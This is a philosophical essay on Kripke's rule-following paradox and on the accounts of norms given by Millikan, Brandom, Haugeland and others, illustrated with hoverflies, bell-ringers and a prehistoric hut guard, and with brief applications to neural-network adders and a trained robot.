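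People seldom notice the problem, because they know who made their machines and why. The makers of the first adder wanted sums, so 28 is an error. Kripke accepts this for machines that people designed, but not for one that fell from the sky. People may also dispute whose wishes count, because the cipher clerk could have bought his machine from an ordinary maker of adders and jammed the lever himself. Design can't explain how people mean one thing and not another, because the standard comes from people who already do, and no engineer designed the human brain.

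### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan thinks natural selection can give things purposes, as a designer can. A person who means to follow a rule has a purpose, and she can fail to achieve it. If she had to represent every purpose in her mind, each representation would need a further rule for its use, and so on without end. So the most basic purposes must be ones that nobody represents. Millikan takes these to be biological purposes, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood. The purpose of an organ or mechanism is whatever its ancestors did that explains why organs or mechanisms of that kind have multiplied. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't their purpose, because the noise didn't help anyone's ancestors survive.

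Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't fly straight at the female but turns so as to intercept her. The biologists Collett and Land worked out the rule that his turns fit:

turn = (angle of the target's image on the retina) − (its angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male turns through 130°. Presumably he does not do the calculation. But his ancestors caught females because their turns fitted this rule, and that is why he has the mechanism. On Millikan's view, he therefore has the purpose of conforming to the rule. A blind male has the same purpose, although he has no disposition to turn at all. If the wind happens to blow a male round to the correct angle, he conforms to the rule only by accident.

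Millikan then invents a *quoverfly* rule, which is the same except that the fly must do nothing if the image moves in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. Suppose no male ever saw a female's image move at those speeds. Both rules then fit every past success. Millikan answers that conforming to the quoverfly rule does not explain the ancestors' success, because the explanation works just as well without the extra clause. In the same way, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is red and fur-lined.

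She then supposes that every normal hoverfly has a blind spot at those speeds and does sit still. The quoverfly rule now matches the flies' dispositions exactly, but their purpose is still to conform to the original rule, because sitting still never helped an ancestor to mate. Her account improves on dispositionalism because it allows even a whole species to be regularly wrong.

Evolution didn't select people for using the sign "+", so Millikan needs purposes that come from learning. If a rat falls ill soon after eating something, it avoids that taste from then on. A rat that falls ill after eating soap thereby acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness. On this model, the woman's purpose of adding would come from inherited ways of learning together with her own schooling.

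Burgess would object to the word "purpose". In his view, a Darwinian can say what a natural heart does but not what it is for, because evolution, unlike the maker of an artificial heart, intends nothing. Millikan could do without the word, since she needs only the claim that a history of selection gives a standard that a particular heart or fly may fail to meet.

A more serious worry is that the extra clause in the quoverfly rule counts as extra only if the original rule really is simpler, and Millikan admits that she assumes an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. The philosopher David Lewis used the same assumption to answer Kripke, arguing that people mean plus and not quus because quus is less natural, "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. If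 he is right, Millikan's answer may fail for arithmetic even if it works for flies.

### Flies and small dark specks

Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't separate properties that always occurred together. His example, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), is a frog that snaps at flies but will also snap at a lead pellet. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark things moving through the air were flies, so frogs that snapped at such things ate as well as frogs that snapped at flies. Snapping at the pellet is an error if the frog's purpose is to catch flies, but a success if its purpose is to catch small dark moving things. Fodor thought the history of selection supports both descriptions equally.

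A common reply is that selection depends on causes, and two properties can occur together even if only one of them causes the selection. Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. If someone painted them red, they would still reach the bottom.

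This reply rules out the colour of the balls, and it rules out the quoverfly rule in much the same way. It helps less with the frog, because both properties are causes. The frog's eye responds to a fly because the fly is small, dark and moving, and the frog survives because the fly is food. Millikan can say that the frog has more than one purpose, just as her hoverfly has the proximal purpose of turning correctly and the distal purpose of catching females. When the hoverfly chases a distant bird, he fulfils the proximal purpose but not the distal one.

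But this doesn't settle how to describe the distal purpose. Conforming to "catch flies", "catch food" or "catch whatever around here is good to eat" would explain the ancestors' success about equally well, and none of these rules contains a clause that the explanation doesn't need. The three would stop agreeing if someone released poisonous flies into the pond. Millikan therefore seems to have a good answer to bizarre rules, if we grant her natural properties, but a much weaker one to sensible rules that happened to agree.

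Arithmetic raises a similar difficulty. The fact that the woman added small numbers correctly is enough to explain why her past sums worked out. None of those successes depended on what she would have done with numbers too long for anyone to read.

### An adder that nobody designed

A trained neural network differs from the woman because its weights, like those of the tidying robot, fix an output for every input it can take. A small network that adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible inputs, and an engineer could run all of them in a morning. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and room for 1,000 of them has about 10^4,699 possible full-length inputs. Nobody could run them all, but the model as it stands has a definite response to each one, so we don't have to imagine a larger brain, as we do for the woman.

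This eases the finitude problem without removing it, since some numbers are too long for the model to take in. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, consider the suggestion that a language model has something like a disposition covering new cases. They reply that a sceptic can still ask how anyone knows the disposition is for plus and not quus. In their addition tests, models were almost always right on numbers no longer than those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six methods from earlier research delayed the collapse to longer numbers in many cases but did not eliminate it.

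For inputs that fit, though, the sceptic's question about which function the model computes has an answer, and one can find parts of it by running the model. But the weights don't determine which outputs are errors. Suppose that the small network gives the correct sum for 9,990 pairs and fails to carry in the other ten. Two engineers could agree about every weight and every output and still disagree about whether the network makes mistakes. One could say that it adds and makes ten mistakes, and the other that it computes, without any mistakes, the function that its 10,000 outputs define.

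Kripke's point about machines applies to both the chip and the weights. If a faulty chip multiplies two of the weights incorrectly, it has broken down, because people designed it to multiply. Nobody designed the weights, but the engineers wanted a network that adds, and by their standard the ten outputs are wrong. Now suppose Smith prepared the training examples and included all ten wrong answers. The training procedure then rewarded the network for answering 28. By the engineers' standard 28 is still an error, but by Millikan's test, applied to training, it is correct, because the procedure kept these weights for matching Smith's answers.

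If the clerk had been more careful than Smith, the two standards would have agreed on every example, and we could not tell from the training history which one the network had learned to meet. Fodor's objection would then apply to the network as it does to the frog, and equally to any motivations that training might select.

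## Why does Brandom deny that norms are regularities?

Kripke's sceptic asks which rule a person has been following. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom asks the more general question of what it takes for there to be a norm at all. He needs an answer because he wants to explain meaning in terms of norms. Many philosophers of language start from representation, the relation by which words and thoughts stand for things. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* explains that Brandom wants to replace representation with concepts drawn from social practice, and to treat the social norm as a basic concept. If norms were only regularities of behaviour, his theory would make meaning a matter of regular behaviour too.

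Brandom credits Kant with connecting norms to thought, a reading that Kiesselbach (2012) describes in *Constructing Commitment*. On this reading, someone who judges that the baker's is shut commits herself to accepting some further judgments and rejecting others. Someone who intends to be home by six commits herself to leaving in time. Either can fail to do what she has committed herself to, and others can then hold it against her.

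### Rules for applying rules

Kant thought of these commitments as laws that people give themselves, and we naturally imagine a law as having a definite wording. Regulism is the view that all norms have a definite wording, and on pages 20 and 21 Brandom argues against it with a regress that he finds in Wittgenstein.

Suppose a hostel puts up a sign telling guests to take off wet shoes at the door. A guest keeps on boots that are damp with dew. Whether he has broken the rule depends on whether damp boots count as wet, and he may be wrong about that. So the hostel adds a second sign defining wet shoes as ones that leave a mark on a paper towel. But he can press too lightly, or mistake a smear of mud for water. A third sign explaining how hard to press and what counts as a mark would contain more words that he can misapply.

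Real hostels stop after one or two signs, because guests know well enough how to apply them. A regulist can't rely on this, since knowing how to apply a sign correctly means being able to meet a standard, and he holds that every standard is an explicit rule. His position leads to a regress:

1. Every norm is an explicit rule.
2. To act correctly under an explicit rule, a person must apply it correctly.
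3. Applying a rule correctly means meeting a norm for its application.
4. By step 1, that norm is another explicit rule, which she must also apply correctly, and so on without end.

Kant saw this difficulty in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he warned that any rule for applying rules would itself take judgment to apply. He remarked that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still make mistakes in using them. Kiesselbach notes that Brandom acknowledges this warning in a footnote on page 657, though he thinks Kant made very little of it.

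A regulist might reply that the first sign is enough on its own, because it already tells guests to take off wet shoes. That is true if we take the sign's meaning for granted. But the sign has this meaning only because there is a correct way to use the word "wet". This is another norm, so the regulist has to find an explicit rule for it as well.

Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, gives a version of the regress that depends on this point about words. Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. One rule of English might be "Call a thing 'red' only if it is red." This rule is about an English word, so it belongs to a *metalanguage*, a language for talking about another language. To obey the rule, and not merely behave in a way that fits it, a child has to understand it, which means she must already have learned the metalanguage. But to learn the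 metalanguage she would have to learn to obey *its* rules, which belong to a meta-metalanguage, and so on, so she could never begin. The problem remains if the metalanguage is just more English, because then she would have to understand English before she could learn it.

Lewis Carroll told a story with the same structure in 1895. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, which follows from two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles writes down the rule that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this rule as a third premise, but still doesn't accept Z and asks for a further rule connecting all three premises with Z. This repeats with each new rule, so Achilles never gets his conclusion. The Tortoise accepts every rule but won't draw the inference, and adding more rules can't make him draw it.

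Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on "primitive correctnesses of performance implicit in practice" (p. 21). *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) describes these as a matter of know-how. Brandom writes that someone knows how to ride a bicycle or draw an inference if she can distinguish in practice between correct and incorrect ways of doing it, both in her own performance and in other people's (p. 23). She may not be able to put the difference into words.

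### Which regularity?

Regularism is the view that any norms implicit in what people do are simply patterns in their behavior. In its simplest form, which Brandom discusses on pages 26 to 28, a performance is correct if it continues the pattern of past performances and incorrect if it breaks that pattern.

Simple regularism stops the regress at once, because a child can behave regularly before she understands any rule. Brandom points out that only the theorist who describes her behaviour has to apply a rule correctly, and the child does not. Sellars considered a similar solution but thought that mere conformity left too much to accident. He held that a honeybee makes each turn of its complicated dance *because of* the dance's pattern, as a result of how bees evolved, although no bee has the pattern in mind.

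Brandom worries instead that things are regular or irregular only with respect to a particular regularity. Suppose a traveller reaches a village on a Monday and hears the church bell ring at noon every day through Saturday. On Sunday it rings at ten, and he decides that the ringer has made a mistake. The Sunday bell is irregular with respect to the pattern "noon every day" but regular with respect to "noon from Monday to Saturday, ten on Sunday", and the first six bells fit both patterns.

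The six noon bells also fit endlessly many other patterns. Just as one can find a formula that runs through three points and any fourth, one can find a pattern that contains the six noon bells and a seventh at any time. So if a correct bell is one that fits *some* pattern in the earlier bells, any time on Sunday is correct. If it has to fit *every* such pattern, no time is correct, because different patterns put Sunday's bell at different times. Until the regularist chooses one pattern and says why it is privileged, he has not explained which performances are mistakes.

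Brandom writes on page 28 that there is "simply no such thing as the pattern or regularity" in a stretch of past behaviour. He calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral districts in odd shapes to include the voters one wants. With enough freedom over the boundaries, one can likewise define a regularity that includes any performance one wants.

Kiesselbach calls this a problem of underdetermination, but the simple regularist faces the worse problem of indeterminacy. The traveller can settle his doubts by asking the priest, who has a timetable. But the regularist thinks that the norm *is* the pattern in the ringing so far, not something separate, like a timetable, that the ringing is evidence for. If the ringing has many patterns, then on his view no further fact settles which of them is the norm.

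The regularist could say that the simplest pattern is the privileged one. David Lewis's preference for natural properties over artificial ones is a more careful version of this idea. It would exclude the bizarre patterns, but real norms are often more complicated than the behaviour they have governed so far. In chess, a pawn that has just advanced two squares can sometimes be captured as if it had moved only one. A club might play for a month without this capture ever being possible. The simplest pattern in that month's moves would omit it, yet a player who made it the following month would be playing correctly. The regularist could include what the members say when they teach the game, but then he is relying on explicit rules again.

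A longer record would not settle which pattern the ringer should follow. Suppose the traveller stays for a year, and the bell rings at noon on all 313 days that aren't Sundays, at ten on 49 Sundays, and at noon on the other three. Perhaps the ringer forgot what day it was on those three Sundays. Or perhaps the bell is supposed to ring at noon when the bishop visits, and he visited three times. The record fits both a simple pattern with three exceptions and a more complicated pattern with none. The regularist can't call the three noon rings exceptions without having already decided what the ringer should have done.

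### Nobody acts against their own dispositions

We can next consider what the ringer is disposed to do, as well as what he has done. If we leave aside Kripke's finitude problem, his dispositions rule out many patterns that his past behavior alone can't.

Brandom has a separate reply to this, on pages 28 and 29. One Saturday the ringer goes to a wedding, drinks a good deal and gets home at three. He oversleeps and rings the Sunday bell at eleven. He has obviously made a mistake. But he is disposed to oversleep after a late night and a lot of wine, so if ringing correctly means ringing in accordance with his dispositions, he rang correctly.

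Smith's habit of forgetting to carry raised this difficulty for one kind of error, but Brandom's point applies to everything anyone does. Whatever a person does, she was disposed to do it in her circumstances, so on such a theory the ringer can no more make a mistake than a planet can.

Jared Warren's restriction to normal situations would exclude the effects of the wine, but the ringer's dispositions contain no instruction to ignore them.

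### Creatures that punish one another

When the ringer is late, the villagers complain. So a theorist might explain mistakes better by studying how people respond to a performance than by studying the person who produces it.

In *Heidegger on Being a Person*, a free interpretation of *Being and Time*, Haugeland (1982) develops this idea without assuming that anybody can think or talk. He imagines a community of creatures that are conformists by nature. They imitate one another, and they are also *censorious*, meaning that they tend to see to it that their neighbours behave likewise and to suppress variation. To do this, they must be able to respond differently to different things and to change one another's dispositions, for example by punishment.

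Haugeland compares the result to the formation of herds. If grazing animals tend to move towards each other, they will end up in distinct groups. Similarly, conformism draws the creatures' dispositions into clusters, so that they come to act alike in similar circumstances. New members acquire the dispositions of the old ones, so a cluster can outlast many generations. Haugeland calls the clusters norms, and not just habits, because censure maintains them. A creature that deviates has done what one is "not supposed to" do. The norms don't have to benefit anyone, unlike conventions as Lewis understood them, which persist because it is rational for each person to conform.

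This clearly improves on the account of the bell-ringer. Haugeland pairs every disposition to do A in circumstances C with a second disposition, to censure failures to do A in C. Because the two are distinct, a creature can do what it is disposed to do and still be punished for it, even by itself. It can therefore make something like a mistake, which is different from a failure. On Haugeland's view, an ape that pokes at bananas with a stick may succeed or fail but can't misuse the stick, whereas a person who carves graffiti with a screwdriver is misusing it even if the carving turns out well.

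Brandom examines an account of this kind on pages 34 to 36. On this account, treating a performance as incorrect means punishing it, or responding in a way that makes similar performances less likely. Rewards make them more likely. One can describe this without using words like "correct" or "ought". In his example, the members of a prehistoric community may enter a certain hut only if they display a leaf from the right kind of tree. If someone enters without a leaf, the others beat him with sticks.

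### What the beatings reinforce

Let the tree be an oak, and say that villagers enter the hut forty times in the spring. On thirty occasions they carry a fresh oak leaf, and on ten they come with nothing. A guard beats the ten and leaves the others alone. In the summer there are forty more entries, all with fresh oak leaves. The beatings have evidently worked, but there are at least three regularities that they might have reinforced:

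- Oak: enter only with an oak leaf.
- Green: enter only with something green.
- Hand: never enter empty-handed.

In the spring, the villagers conformed to Oak on thirty occasions out of forty, or 75 per cent, and in the summer they conformed to it every time. Exactly the same is true of Green and of Hand. If reinforcing a regularity means making people conform to it more often, the guard reinforced all three, and by the same amount. They give different results in cases that have not come up:

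| What the person brings | Oak | Green | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fern frond | beating | no beating | no beating |
| A brown oak leaf from last autumn | no beating | beating | no beating |
| A flint axe | beating | beating | no beating |

One could add stranger candidates, such as a rule that requires an oak leaf for the first eighty entries and a pine cone after that. But Oak, Green and Hand are all sensible rules, so preferring natural properties would do little to help us choose between them. Millikan's account had the same problem in the frog case.

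Brandom concludes, on page 36, that there is no such thing as *the* regularity being reinforced. This may seem hasty, because the guard's behaviour has causes. If the sight of an oak leaf is what stops him from striking, he would beat someone who came with a fern and let someone with a brown oak leaf pass. Oak then fits his dispositions, while Green and Hand do not, so there seems to be a fact about what he punishes.

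But reinforcement involves both the guard and the villager whose habits he changes, and she has dispositions of her own. Perhaps the beating has left her disposed to bring anything green, and she has brought oak leaves all summer only because an oak grows beside her door. She would then bring a fern if she picked one up, and the guard would punish her for it. There is a definite fact about what each of them would do, and both of them played a part in the reinforcement. The household robot could be in the villager's position if its reward function counts toys in the box but its habit in the training rooms is to carry them to the door. Brandom's conclusion therefore needs only the premise that nothing in the process makes one creature's regularity the standard for the other, even if the facts about both are definite.

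Another of Haugeland's examples shows how much the lesson learned depends on the learner. He imagines a community whose members are entire beehives. If anyone stings a bee, her hive tends to stop whatever its bees were recently and conspicuously doing. Other hives can therefore keep a hive away from a forbidden flower by stinging the sisters of any bee that visits it. Haugeland uses the case to explain why the hive, not the single bee, misbehaves. But the bee that strayed was at once visiting that flower, visiting a yellow flower and flying downwind, and which of these her hive gives up depends on which is conspicuous to it. That may be a definite fact about the physiology of bees, and someone who knew it could predict what the hive would do next. It would not follow that the hive had learned the right lesson, since a hive that gave up all yellow flowers would also be doing what its physiology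 led it to do.

### Beatings that nobody deserved

The guard might seem to set the standard, since he does the punishing. If so, his dispositions to punish determine the norm, and the villager with the fern is wrong.

One foggy morning a woman goes into the hut with an oak leaf in her hair. The guard doesn't see the leaf and beats her. He was wrong to do so, because she had done nothing wrong. But if his dispositions determine the norm, we can't say this. He is disposed to beat anyone whose leaf he can't see, so the norm must be that people should carry a leaf that he can see, and she violated it. Brandom also objects to the reinforcement account because people can assess a performance correctly or incorrectly. The account allows for the villagers' mistakes only by making the guard infallible, as the bell-ringer was before.

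Each of Haugeland's creatures is both a potential offender and a guardian of the tradition, so the others might beat the guard for beating the woman. Yet this second beating raises the same questions as the first. It could reinforce a rule against beating people who have leaves, beating women, or beating anybody in fog. The villagers who gave it may also have been wrong, if the leaf fell into the woman's hair only after he beat her. Further levels of punishment don't help, for much the same reason that further signs didn't help the hostel.

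A better answer for Haugeland is that the norm belongs to the community's whole cluster of dispositions. A beating by one short-sighted guard then counts as a deviation. Brandom separately considers whether the agreement of many assessors can provide a standard that no single assessor provides. He keeps the idea that people institute norms by sanctioning one another, but on page 42 he distinguishes it from the idea that sanctioning is only reinforcement, which he rejects.

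### Two different complaints

Brandom makes two objections to regularism that are easy to confuse. The first is that behaviour shows many regularities, so none of them is *the* regularity. The second is that even if there were only one, it would not be a norm, because departing from a regularity is not in itself a mistake.

Even if an objective measure of naturalness picked out exactly one regularity in people's behaviour, that regularity would not be enough to make a norm. Suppose the regularity is that everyone in a village drinks tea at four in the afternoon. One day a man has his tea at five. His behaviour is now irregular, and no redescription can make it regular. But he has done nothing wrong, because nobody in the village minds when anybody drinks tea.

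Even if a unique regularity were found, which would answer the gerrymandering objection, the objection about mistakes would still stand. For example, astronomers were considering only one law when Uranus left its computed path, but the planet had not made a mistake.

An account of norms can also make progress on mistakes without helping to identify a unique norm. Haugeland's creatures, unlike the tea-drinkers, treat certain departures as unacceptable and not merely as odd. Brandom would say that this is still only a fact about what they do to each other. But even someone who thought it was enough for a norm would have to say whether the norm at the hut was Oak or Green.

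The complaint about mistakes is the harder one to answer, but it shows only that a regularity *by itself* is not a norm, which is less than Brandom wants. A norm might still be a regularity together with some further fact that can be stated without normative words. Millikan's history of selection is a candidate, and it does allow for error. Brandom claims on page 41 that attempts to reduce norms to something else either leave no room for error or rely on "already normative raw materials". That seems right about simple regularism, dispositions and reinforcement, but three failures don't establish that every such attempt must fail. Using his dilemma against Millikan would require showing where her account of selection goes wrong.

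Other philosophers doubt Brandom's alternative to regularism. Heath (2001), in *Brandom et les sources de la normativité*, finds Brandom's argument about the source of norms inconclusive and offers the account he thinks Brandom should have given. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that Brandom's theory does no better than the reductive ones he criticizes, because the people in the prehistoric community he describes have only their dispositions to punish one another to institute norms with.

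## Can a community's corrections fix what counts as correct?

Kripke accepts his sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a person makes it true that she means plus. His *sceptical solution* is to ask when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, and what use it is to them to say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he compares this to David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume could find nothing in a single event that forced the next one to happen, so he explained talk of causes by how events of one kind regularly follow events of another. Kripke similarly explains talk of meaning by looking beyond the single speaker to the people around her.

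Kripke gives the example of a man called Jones. *Making Meaning* (Reinikainen, 2024) quotes Kripke's condition for when Jones may say that he means addition by "plus". Jones may say so whenever he feels confident that he can go on giving correct answers in new cases, though others may correct him. His neighbours may say it of him as long as his answers agree with the ones they are inclined to give. They will overlook an occasional difference if they can see it as a slip in the usual procedure. If he starts answering 5 whenever the numbers get large, they will stop saying that he means addition.

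People have a practical reason for talking this way. A customer who says that the grocer means plus is willing to let him work out her bill because she expects him to get the same answer she would. On Kripke's account, people won't say that the grocer means plus if he doesn't say "125", and his meaning plus doesn't explain why he says it, though we might expect it to.

This lets Kripke say that Smith, who forgets to carry, is mistaken when he answers 28 for 19 + 19. Smith's own dispositions couldn't show this, but his neighbours all get 38 and correct him.

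These conditions refer to other people, so they can't apply to someone considered in isolation. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, says that Kripke treats Wittgenstein's argument against a private language as a direct corollary of the points about rules. Kripke doesn't conclude that Robinson Crusoe can't add. He thinks that if we say Crusoe follows rules on his island, we are applying to him the tests we apply to one another.

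### Does the solution undermine itself?

Wright and Boghossian argue that a view of this kind can't be confined to sentences about meaning. Whether "Snow is white" is true depends on what the sentence means and on what snow is like, so if there is no fact about what it means, there is no fact about whether it is true. The same goes for every other sentence, including "There are no facts about meaning."

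Boghossian adds that the view is inconsistent. To say that some sentences don't state facts, one needs a substantial notion of truth, on which it is a real question whether a given sentence can be true or false. But a sentence can be true only if it has a truth condition, which is part of its meaning. So someone who denies that there are facts about meaning must also deny that there are facts about truth conditions, and must therefore give up the substantial notion of truth needed to state the view.

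The usual defence is that Kripke's Wittgenstein never had a substantial notion of truth. Saying that it is true that Jones means plus is just saying that Jones means plus, and anyone entitled to say one is entitled to say the other. George Wilson, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, distinguishes the conclusion that no fact *of the sort the sceptic was looking for* makes it the case that Jones means plus from the conclusion that nobody means anything. The sceptical solution accepts only the first. Šumonja, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Semantic Factualism*, goes further and holds that, for Kripke's Wittgenstein, facts about meaning exist simply because we ordinarily say so. Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, keeps to the older reading, on which the solution resembles expressivism in ethics, the view that someone who calls lying wrong is expressing an attitude rather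 than reporting a fact.

The defence seems to rescue Kripke from inconsistency. But if it is a fact that Jones means plus only in the sense that people ordinarily say so, then in a valley where people ordinarily said that Jones meant quus, that would be a fact in the same sense. Appealing to the community therefore can't show which of the two valleys is right about him.

### Who does the assessing?

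One could define a correct answer as one that the community accepts. Kripke warns that this would only be a community-wide version of the dispositional view, open to at least some of the same criticisms. Wright came closer to accepting the definition in a 1980 book, where he wrote that a single speaker answers to the agreement of her community, while the community answers to no further authority. Brandom treats both philosophers as defenders of a theory of communal assessment (*Making It Explicit*, pp. 37–41), which is fairer to Wright than to Kripke.

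The theory can at least explain why the short-sighted guard made a mistake when he beat a woman for entering the hut with an oak leaf in her hair. The rest of the village would have let her in.

Brandom's main objection is that communities don't assess anything. When someone in a village acts, one villager may shout, another may frown, and a third may not notice. Anyone who speaks of the village's verdict is imagining the village as a person who does what only individual villagers do. Some groups do reach verdicts, as when a parish council votes, but a vote counts as the council's verdict only because there are rules about who may vote and how many votes are enough. Those rules are themselves norms, so a theory meant to explain all norms can't start from them.

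If the community's verdict is whatever most of its members would say, we need to know who the members are. A parrot, a two-year-old and a visitor who has lived in the village for a month all make noises when somebody approaches the hut, and we have to decide which of them count. Brandom thinks a member is someone who *ought* to conform to the community's norms, which makes "member" a normative word. The theorist could avoid this by counting everyone who behaves as the villagers do, but then he has to say which of the many regularities in their behaviour he means. He could also let the experts decide. But "expert" is a normative word too, because people defer to quacks, and an expert is someone to whom people ought to defer, not just someone to whom they do.

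The theory also makes the whole community infallible. If everyone in a village forgets to carry, and so agrees that 19 + 19 is 28, the theory counts them as right, even though they will put out too few chairs when two groups of 19 come to supper. A defender could reply that the villagers use "+" for a different function. But the same reply is available whenever a whole community seems to have made a mistake, so the theory never allows a whole community to be wrong.

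### Keeping score

Brandom keeps the idea that norms come from how people treat one another, but he drops the community as judge. His account has two *normative statuses*, commitment and entitlement, which are roughly obligation and permission. It also has *normative attitudes*, such as attributing a commitment to someone else or acknowledging one's own. He holds that attitudes institute statuses, meaning that there were no commitments until creatures began to treat each other as having them.

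If treating someone as having broken a norm only meant hitting him, we would be back to the beatings at the hut. So Brandom describes another kind of sanction on page 43. The villagers might respond to a man who enters the hut without a leaf by treating him as no longer entitled to attend the weekly festival. His punishment is the loss of a permission, not a physical injury. If he attends anyway, he has broken another norm, and the villagers may respond by withdrawing a further entitlement. Some of these chains may end in a beating, but Brandom sees no reason why they all should, and he says that it can be norms all the way down.

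In conversation, people keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements much as players keep score. Say that Tom tells Nadia the house key is in his blue coat. Nadia believes that the blue coat went to the cleaner's this morning. Tom hasn't heard about this, and if she asked him, he would say that the key was in the house. Nadia now has to keep what Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, calls a double set of books:

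- In one she enters what Tom acknowledges, which is that the key is in the house.
- In the other she enters what follows from his claim together with what she herself takes to be true, which is that the key is at the cleaner's.

She needs to track what Tom believes to predict where he will look, and what she herself takes to be true to find the key. Tom keeps track of her in the same two ways, and he may know that she has mixed up two blue coats. No one keeps an official record that settles which of them is right.

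This structure is supposed to give Brandom what the communal theory lacked. Every scorekeeper distinguishes what someone takes to be correct from what is correct, and can apply the distinction to any number of other people, even when they all agree with one another. Brandom thinks objectivity consists in people sharing this distinction, even if they never agree on how to apply it.

He does not claim to have explained norms in non-normative terms. On page 626 he writes that talk of statuses can be exchanged only for talk of how people *ought* to adopt and change their attitudes, not for talk of the attitudes they actually have. Gideon Rosen found this unhelpful. In a comparison that Kiesselbach quotes, he says one might as well explain that a painting is an authentic Vermeer just in case it is correctly attributed to Vermeer, which is true but would not help a dealer tell whether a painting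 is authentic.

### What was John punished for?

Hattiangadi supports her charge against Brandom with an example, which Salis quotes. John and Emma belong to the community that Brandom describes, whose members can't yet think or talk. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red." Emma attributes certain commitments to him, which can only mean that she becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances. When he is later punished, the question is whether he had broken a commitment to "That's not blue" or one to "That's not grue".

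Brandom can describe what Emma does in normative words, but her dispositions to punish don't pick out a norm, just as the guard's didn't at the hut. Hattiangadi considers two ways out for him. The first is that Emma detects a commitment John already has. But then the commitment existed before anybody's attitude to it, which conflicts with Brandom's claim that we create norms. The second is that we, who are telling the story, settle what John is committed to by interpreting him in our own normative vocabulary. But then the implicit norms of John's community depend on our explicit attributions, and the regress of explicit rules starts again.

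Salis replies that she treats Brandom's sanctions as if they were all beatings. He relies on a distinction, emphasised by Heath, between *external* sanctions, which condition behaviour, and *internal* ones, which change what a person is entitled to do. On this reading, even a blow with a stick can be a move in a game, because the players already have expectations of one another. Members of the practice know what John was punished for, so the question arises only for outsiders.

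Heath himself raises a difficulty about internal sanctions. A parent says, "No, I won't pass it to you until you ask nicely for it." This ordinary sanction looks external, since it works by withholding something the child wants. That seems important, because this is how people first join practices. A small child can feel the lack of potatoes before she recognises an entitlement to them, and so before she can feel the loss of that entitlement. The ratings people use to train language models also seem external in this sense.

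Heath then reconstructs the practice as a game between two people. Each makes moves that create expectations, and each responds favorably or unfavorably to the other's moves depending on whether they meet those expectations. The game can settle into any of several equilibria, patterns that neither player has a reason to leave. This is an improvement on one creature hitting another, because both sides now contribute.

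But the guard and the villager at the hut had reached an equilibrium too. Both got what they expected all summer, although she had learned to bring something green and he was disposed to let in only people with oak leaves. Both are participants in the practice, but they would give different answers if asked what the spring beatings had been for, and each would be sure of being right. Salis's claim that participants already know the norm holds for practices whose members would agree in new cases, but it doesn't explain what makes a norm apply to a fern before anyone has brought one.

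### What a dollar is worth

Kiesselbach admits that Brandom's account is circular but argues, using paper money as a model, that the circularity is harmless. A dollar note has value because enough people are disposed to exchange goods for it, and given that it has value, each of them is right to accept it. The circularity is in how money works, not in the explanation of it. Individuals can still be mistaken, as someone would be who thought a new Rolls-Royce was worth only $1,000, even though its value is just what people will give for it. Nobody has to punish him for the mistake, which others can use to their advantage.

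Kiesselbach thinks that theorists are part of the system they describe. Suppose an economist announces in a small market that a note is worth one loaf, when everybody else would give two. If she means it, she will be willing to trade a note for one loaf, and people will queue up to trade with her until the price moves towards hers or she runs out of notes. She can't send them away by saying that she was only describing the market.

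He treats statements about meaning in the same way. A customer orders water, and the waiter brings tea, because he uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99 per cent H₂O. She tells him that in a restaurant "water" means clear H₂O. Her statement helps make itself correct, since the waiter will now go by it when he deals with her. If she had given in and ordered "cold bottled H₂O without any added substances", his usage would have become the correct one between them. In a larger group, correcting the one speaker who differs usually takes less effort than adapting to him.

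On Kiesselbach's view, when we say that the teacher's series does not go straight from 1000 to 1004, we report a fact, but we also show how we ourselves use "+2" and contribute to the practice that makes this step wrong. The series has no end, but he says that our dispositions to continue it are no more mysterious than a computer's disposition to keep adding 1, if we ignore that computers wear out and make errors.

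Kripke would object that which of a computer's outputs are errors depends on what somebody wanted it to compute. Kiesselbach would presumably answer that our corrections settle this too. But they settle it only for the cases we actually correct, and the dispositions behind our corrections may themselves be faulty.

The comparison with money also fails because the villagers who forget to carry can all be mistaken, whereas a note is worth two loaves if everyone in the market would give two loaves for it. Kiesselbach wants to allow for such shared mistakes. He suggests that we can say a whole community has gone wrong by its own standards, because we can imagine ourselves as members and give our verdict. But he concedes that another theorist could say the community had switched to a new norm, and that a debate between the two theorists would be gratuitous unless they could agree on an inconsistency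 in the new usage. That concession supports the sceptic's claim that nothing settles whether the woman who answers 5 has made a mistake or is following a different rule.

### The observer and the interpreter

Lauer defends Brandom against two opposite complaints, that Brandom reduces norms to behaviour and that he argues in a circle. Lauer thinks Brandom is trying to explain, without using words like "means" or "believes", what people have to *do* to count as talking, which is different from translating what they say. Similarly, someone can explain what counts as a proper serve in tennis without playing tennis.

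An observer who watched Tom and Nadia from outside and knew everything about how they keep their books would see that each of them distinguishes between what the other takes to be correct and what is correct. But she would find only two people with different attitudes. Daniel Laurier drew the natural conclusion that even if everyone in a practice has to *assume* that there are objective commitments, it doesn't follow that there are any.

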